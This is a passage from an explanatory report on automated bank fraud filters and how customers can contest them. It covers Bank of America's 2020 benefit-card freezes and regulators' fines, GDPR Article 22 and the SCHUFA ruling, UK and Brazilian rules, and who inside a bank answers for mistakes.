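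The filter rejected about 188,000 reports that the CFPB counts as wrongly denied. Customers went weeks, and sometimes months, without their benefits, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of their cars. The bank also ran the filter over older claims that it had investigated and paid, and took back the money on more than 11,000 of them. Staff had looked at the evidence for these claims and reached the opposite conclusion, so the bank could have used them to test the filter, but it assumed that the filter was right.

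The bank did not have to decide at machine speed. American law gave it ten business days to investigate a report, and usually up to 45 calendar days if it credited the customer in the meantime. But it lacked the capacity to review accounts. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". For two months that autumn, a fault stopped the freezes from taking effect, and the bank froze most of the flagged accounts together in mid-December. It could have used the delay to review at least some of them.

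The OCC (2022) fined Bank of America $125 million, and the CFPB fined it $100 million. The bank also had to compensate customers, who lost hundreds of millions of dollars according to the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A.* Hill (2026) reports in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* that the OCC ended its order in June 2026.

### Why customers couldn't get mistakes corrected

The filter was poor because it used three flags to decide cases that needed evidence about the individual customer. Every filter produces some false blocks, but these did so much harm because the bank also made them very hard to correct.

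In California, the bank's letters told customers that it had rejected their claims, but not that it had frozen their accounts. Starting in December 2020, it sent a second letter about the freeze several days after the first, but some customers never received one. Customers could report an unauthorised transaction only by telephone, and in the autumn of 2020 they waited more than an hour on average to reach the one department that could take the report. Staff wrongly told some callers that the state had ordered the freeze.

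Although the bank froze the accounts, customers generally had to prove their identity to California's employment department to regain access. The department answered and resolved only 1% of its calls in August 2020, and the bank had not told it about the filter. The bank made exceptions only for customers in hardship whose complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or the press. The OCC's acting head said that the bank had left people without "an effective way to remedy the situation".

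On 18 March 2021 the bank began letting customers unlock their cards by verifying their identity, but it didn't change the filter, which kept rejecting claims until 8 June. A customer wrongly flagged in April still lost the disputed money, but she could get to the rest of her benefits much sooner.

The CFPB's *U.S. Bank National Association* describes a later case that mostly concerned how the bank corrected mistakes. U.S. Bank also froze benefit cards in 2020 on suspicion of fraud. The CFPB faulted it for giving eligible cardholders no adequate way to verify their identities and regain access promptly, and for investigating reports late. The two regulators each fined it $15 million. A bank can therefore break the law by correcting mistakes too slowly, even if it had good reason to freeze the accounts.

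### What an appeal needs

An appeal puts a person back into a decision that software made too fast for anyone to check. It can work only if the customer has five things, and Bank of America's Californian customers went without most of them:

| What the customer needs | What happened in California |
|---|---|
| Notice of the decision | Letters left out the freeze or arrived days after it |
| A person she can reach | Long waits by telephone, and no way to report a theft online or at a branch |
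| Someone with authority to reverse the decision | The bank sent customers to a state department that had not made it |
| A deadline | The law set one, but the bank missed it in some cases |
| Compensation | Regulators ordered it in 2022 |

The person who hears the appeal also needs evidence beyond what the software used, because running the same three indicators again will give her the same answer. The CFPB therefore ordered the bank to consider all relevant information about each claim, and barred it from rejecting claims or freezing these accounts solely because of an automated filter. She also needs the data as it stood when the software decided, which only a good audit trail can provide.

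The CFPB required a lump sum in compensation for each wrongful freeze, so most customers did not have to prove every late fee. Those with larger losses, such as a car, could send evidence to an independent administrator, who would review their cases individually.

Compensation also gives a bank a reason to answer challenges quickly. Suppose it owes €20 for each day of a wrongful freeze, and 1,000 innocent customers a month contest a freeze. If each waits 30 days, the bank owes €600,000 a month. Cutting the wait to three days saves €540,000 a month, which would pay for many reviewers.

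### Mistakes that appeals miss

Suppose a bank freezes 1,000 accounts, 900 belonging to money mules and 100 to innocent customers. Some people in both groups contest the freeze, since a mule has little to lose by doing so. Reviewers unfreeze the accounts of 90% of the innocent customers who contest and, by mistake, 5% of the mules who do.

| | Innocent customers | Mules |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts frozen | 100 | 900 |
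| Contest the freeze | 40 | 180 |
| Get the account back | 36 | 9 |
| Remain frozen | 64 | 891 |

Sixty of the 64 innocent customers whose accounts are still frozen never complained, so better reviewers wouldn't help them. If the bank estimates its error rate from successful appeals, it gets 4.5% (45 of 1,000), less than half the true 10%. Because mules file more than four-fifths of the appeals, reviewers can also easily come to assume, wrongly, that everyone who complains is lying.

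Appeals also miss most wrong approvals. If software releases a payment to a thief, the victim may complain later, but by then the dispute is about who bears the loss. If it lets laundered money through, nobody involved has a reason to complain. Banks need randomised audits to find these mistakes and the innocent customers who don't appeal.

One successful appeal can help many people if the bank looks for other customers the same rule affected. Bank of America didn't do this for the 11,000 claims it had paid and then reversed. Until at least December 2021, it corrected them only when a customer asked.

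### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if she has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let her have a person intervene, give her view and contest the decision.

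A company might try to avoid Article 22 by calling its score mere advice to someone else. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA explained broadly how it calculated her score but kept the details secret, and argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

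The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the question, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation of the score, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score. The CJEU wanted to close that gap. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody invokes the right.

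The judgment covers credit scores, so applying it to fraud is an inference. The inference is strongest when a bank blocks nearly everyone who scores badly on fraud scores it buys from an outside company with its own database. It is weaker when the bank uses its own model, because the bank then holds the score and makes the decision, so it can't claim that someone else has the explanation.

### A ten-second block and a month-long freeze

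In the earlier example, software blocked a customer's €2,000 payment to a builder at 14:03, and she sent it again at 15:26. No person took part in the block. The 83-minute delay probably didn't affect her as seriously as losing a loan would, but it might have if the money had been a house deposit due at 15:00.

Even if Article 22 covers the block, the bank has two plausible exceptions. It could argue that an automatic check is necessary to carry out its contract for instant payments, since nobody can review a payment in ten seconds. It could also look for a law that authorises the check. According to the GDPR's preamble, such a law may cover fraud prevention, but it must also provide safeguards, and a general duty to fight fraud may not be enough. Under either exception, the customer can get her human review after the block, since Article 22 doesn't require a person to look at the payment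 first.

A month-long freeze on an account that receives someone's wages is much harder to defend. It clearly has a significant effect, and the need for speed justifies only the first few minutes. The bank might argue that software was no longer deciding alone once an analyst confirmed the freeze on the second day. A court following the reasoning in the SCHUFA case would probably ask how strongly the analyst relied on the score. A record of analysts catching mistakes planted to test them would be better evidence for the bank than a low override rate.

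The GDPR leaves two gaps here. It generally gives organisations a month to respond to a request of this kind, and up to two more for complex ones, so the customer could miss her rent while the bank was still within its deadline. It also protects only individuals, so Article 22 doesn't help if the builder trades as a company and the bank freezes the company's account.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. In the meantime, the article applies unchanged.

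The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already loosened its version of the prohibition, which now applies mainly to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other significant automated decisions, a bank no longer needs one of the three exceptions, but it must tell the customer about the decision and let her respond, contest it and get a person to intervene. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and an analyst's approval of a freeze without reading the case should not count as such involvement.

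The change removes a legal doubt about the ten-second block but makes little practical difference, since British and European banks can both block first and review later. A British customer facing a month-long freeze has much the same right to a human review as a European one, but a weaker argument that the bank should not have let software decide alone.

### When the bank can't give its reasons

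A bank may freeze an account because it suspects money laundering, and report the customer to the authorities. In the United States, it must not tell anyone involved in the transaction about the report. In the UK, staff can commit the crime of "tipping off" if they reveal a report and this is likely to damage an investigation. A British bank that asks the National Crime Agency for consent to release the money may have to wait seven working days for an answer. If the agency refuses, the bank must wait another 31 days, and a court can extend that period. An innocent customer may therefore be unable to use her account for more than a month, while staff can't tell her why.

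Detailed reasons can help criminals even when there is no report to protect. If a bank tells a thief that it blocked his payment because the payee's account was nine days old, he will use an older account next time. But the bank can usually say something useful without revealing its rules. It can confirm that the account is frozen, since the customer will find out anyway. It can also ask for an invoice or proof of identity and give a date for its answer.

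An independent body can examine information the customer isn't allowed to see. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the protected information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may learn. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service can also accept evidence in confidence.

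This helps only partly, because the customer can't answer an allegation she hasn't heard. Suppose the bank's file shows that she received €9,000 from a suspected thief, to whom she had innocently sold a car. The reviewer can't ask about that payment without revealing the suspicion. But the reviewer could ask for documents on all the large payments she received that year, which would include the contract for the car. Such a review takes time, so it suits a long freeze better than a blocked payment.

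### Brazil's seven-day limit

Brazil has set a much shorter deadline for one kind of decision. According to Zeimarani and colleagues, since September 2025 a bank that marks a customer for suspected fraud in the Pix directory must also reject every Pix payment to or from that customer, except returns of money.

A central bank resolution of 18 September 2026 now requires a well-founded suspicion before a bank marks a customer, and it makes that bank responsible for the marking. The customer can contest the marking and must get a decision within seven days. The resolution also confirms that markings last five years, so a mistaken one could remain in place that long if the customer doesn't contest it.

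It is important to make one bank responsible because the others can't judge its evidence. Otherwise, a second bank that turns the customer away because of the marking could send her back to the first, much as Bank of America sent Californians to the state. The CJEU dealt with a similar problem when it applied Article 22 to the company that produced the score.

Seven days is still a long time for someone who gets her wages through Pix, and she can't contest a marking she doesn't know about. The resolution is less than three months old, so it is too early to tell how many customers will use it or how often banks will reverse their decisions.

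### Who answers inside the bank

The customer needs one organisation to answer to her, but several people inside it may have contributed to the mistake. The builder's payment scored 0.93, and the head of fraud had approved automatic blocks at 0.90 or above. If the model scored new business accounts too high because nobody had tested it on them, the model's owner should answer for that. If the head of fraud lowered the threshold from 0.95 to reduce losses without asking how many legitimate payments the change would stop, she is at fault.

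If an outside supplier had changed the model without warning, the bank might have a claim against the supplier. The customer usually has no contract with the supplier and didn't choose it, so the bank should compensate her first and recover the money afterwards.

Dividing responsibility this way can leave nobody in charge of the whole process. At Bank of America, the filter's designers and the managers of the telephone lines could each have said that the other's work wasn't their responsibility. The CFPB's order names no individual manager and gives the board "ultimate responsibility" for obeying the law. That is appropriate for a failure on this scale, but a board can't monitor every threshold.

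Under the UK's senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager must have a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, regulators can penalise her personally, but they have to show that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

Regulators have used the regime against a manager who depended on a supplier. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier. A similar case could arise at a bank that buys its fraud model, although this one didn't involve fraud software.

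Ben Green's objection to oversight rules also applies here, since a bank may blame a person for a system she had no realistic chance of controlling. The test of reasonable steps partly answers this objection. No manager could have reviewed 188,000 claims herself, but she could have asked why the filter's results contradicted staff findings on 11,000 claims they had already investigated. Before the freezes began, she could also have checked that customers would be able to reach someone.

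The objection holds if the manager lacked the power to act on the answers. Before a bank names her as the person responsible for a system, she should be able to delay its launch, see the supplier's test results, change the threshold, stop the software and hire enough people to hear appeals. If she can do none of these things, naming her only gives the regulator someone to punish.

Personal liability can also make a manager too cautious. If she expects a penalty for letting criminals' money through but none for freezing innocent customers' accounts, she has a reason to keep the threshold for a freeze low. The bank can reduce this bias by judging her on wrongful freezes and how long customers wait for a correction, as well as on fraud losses.
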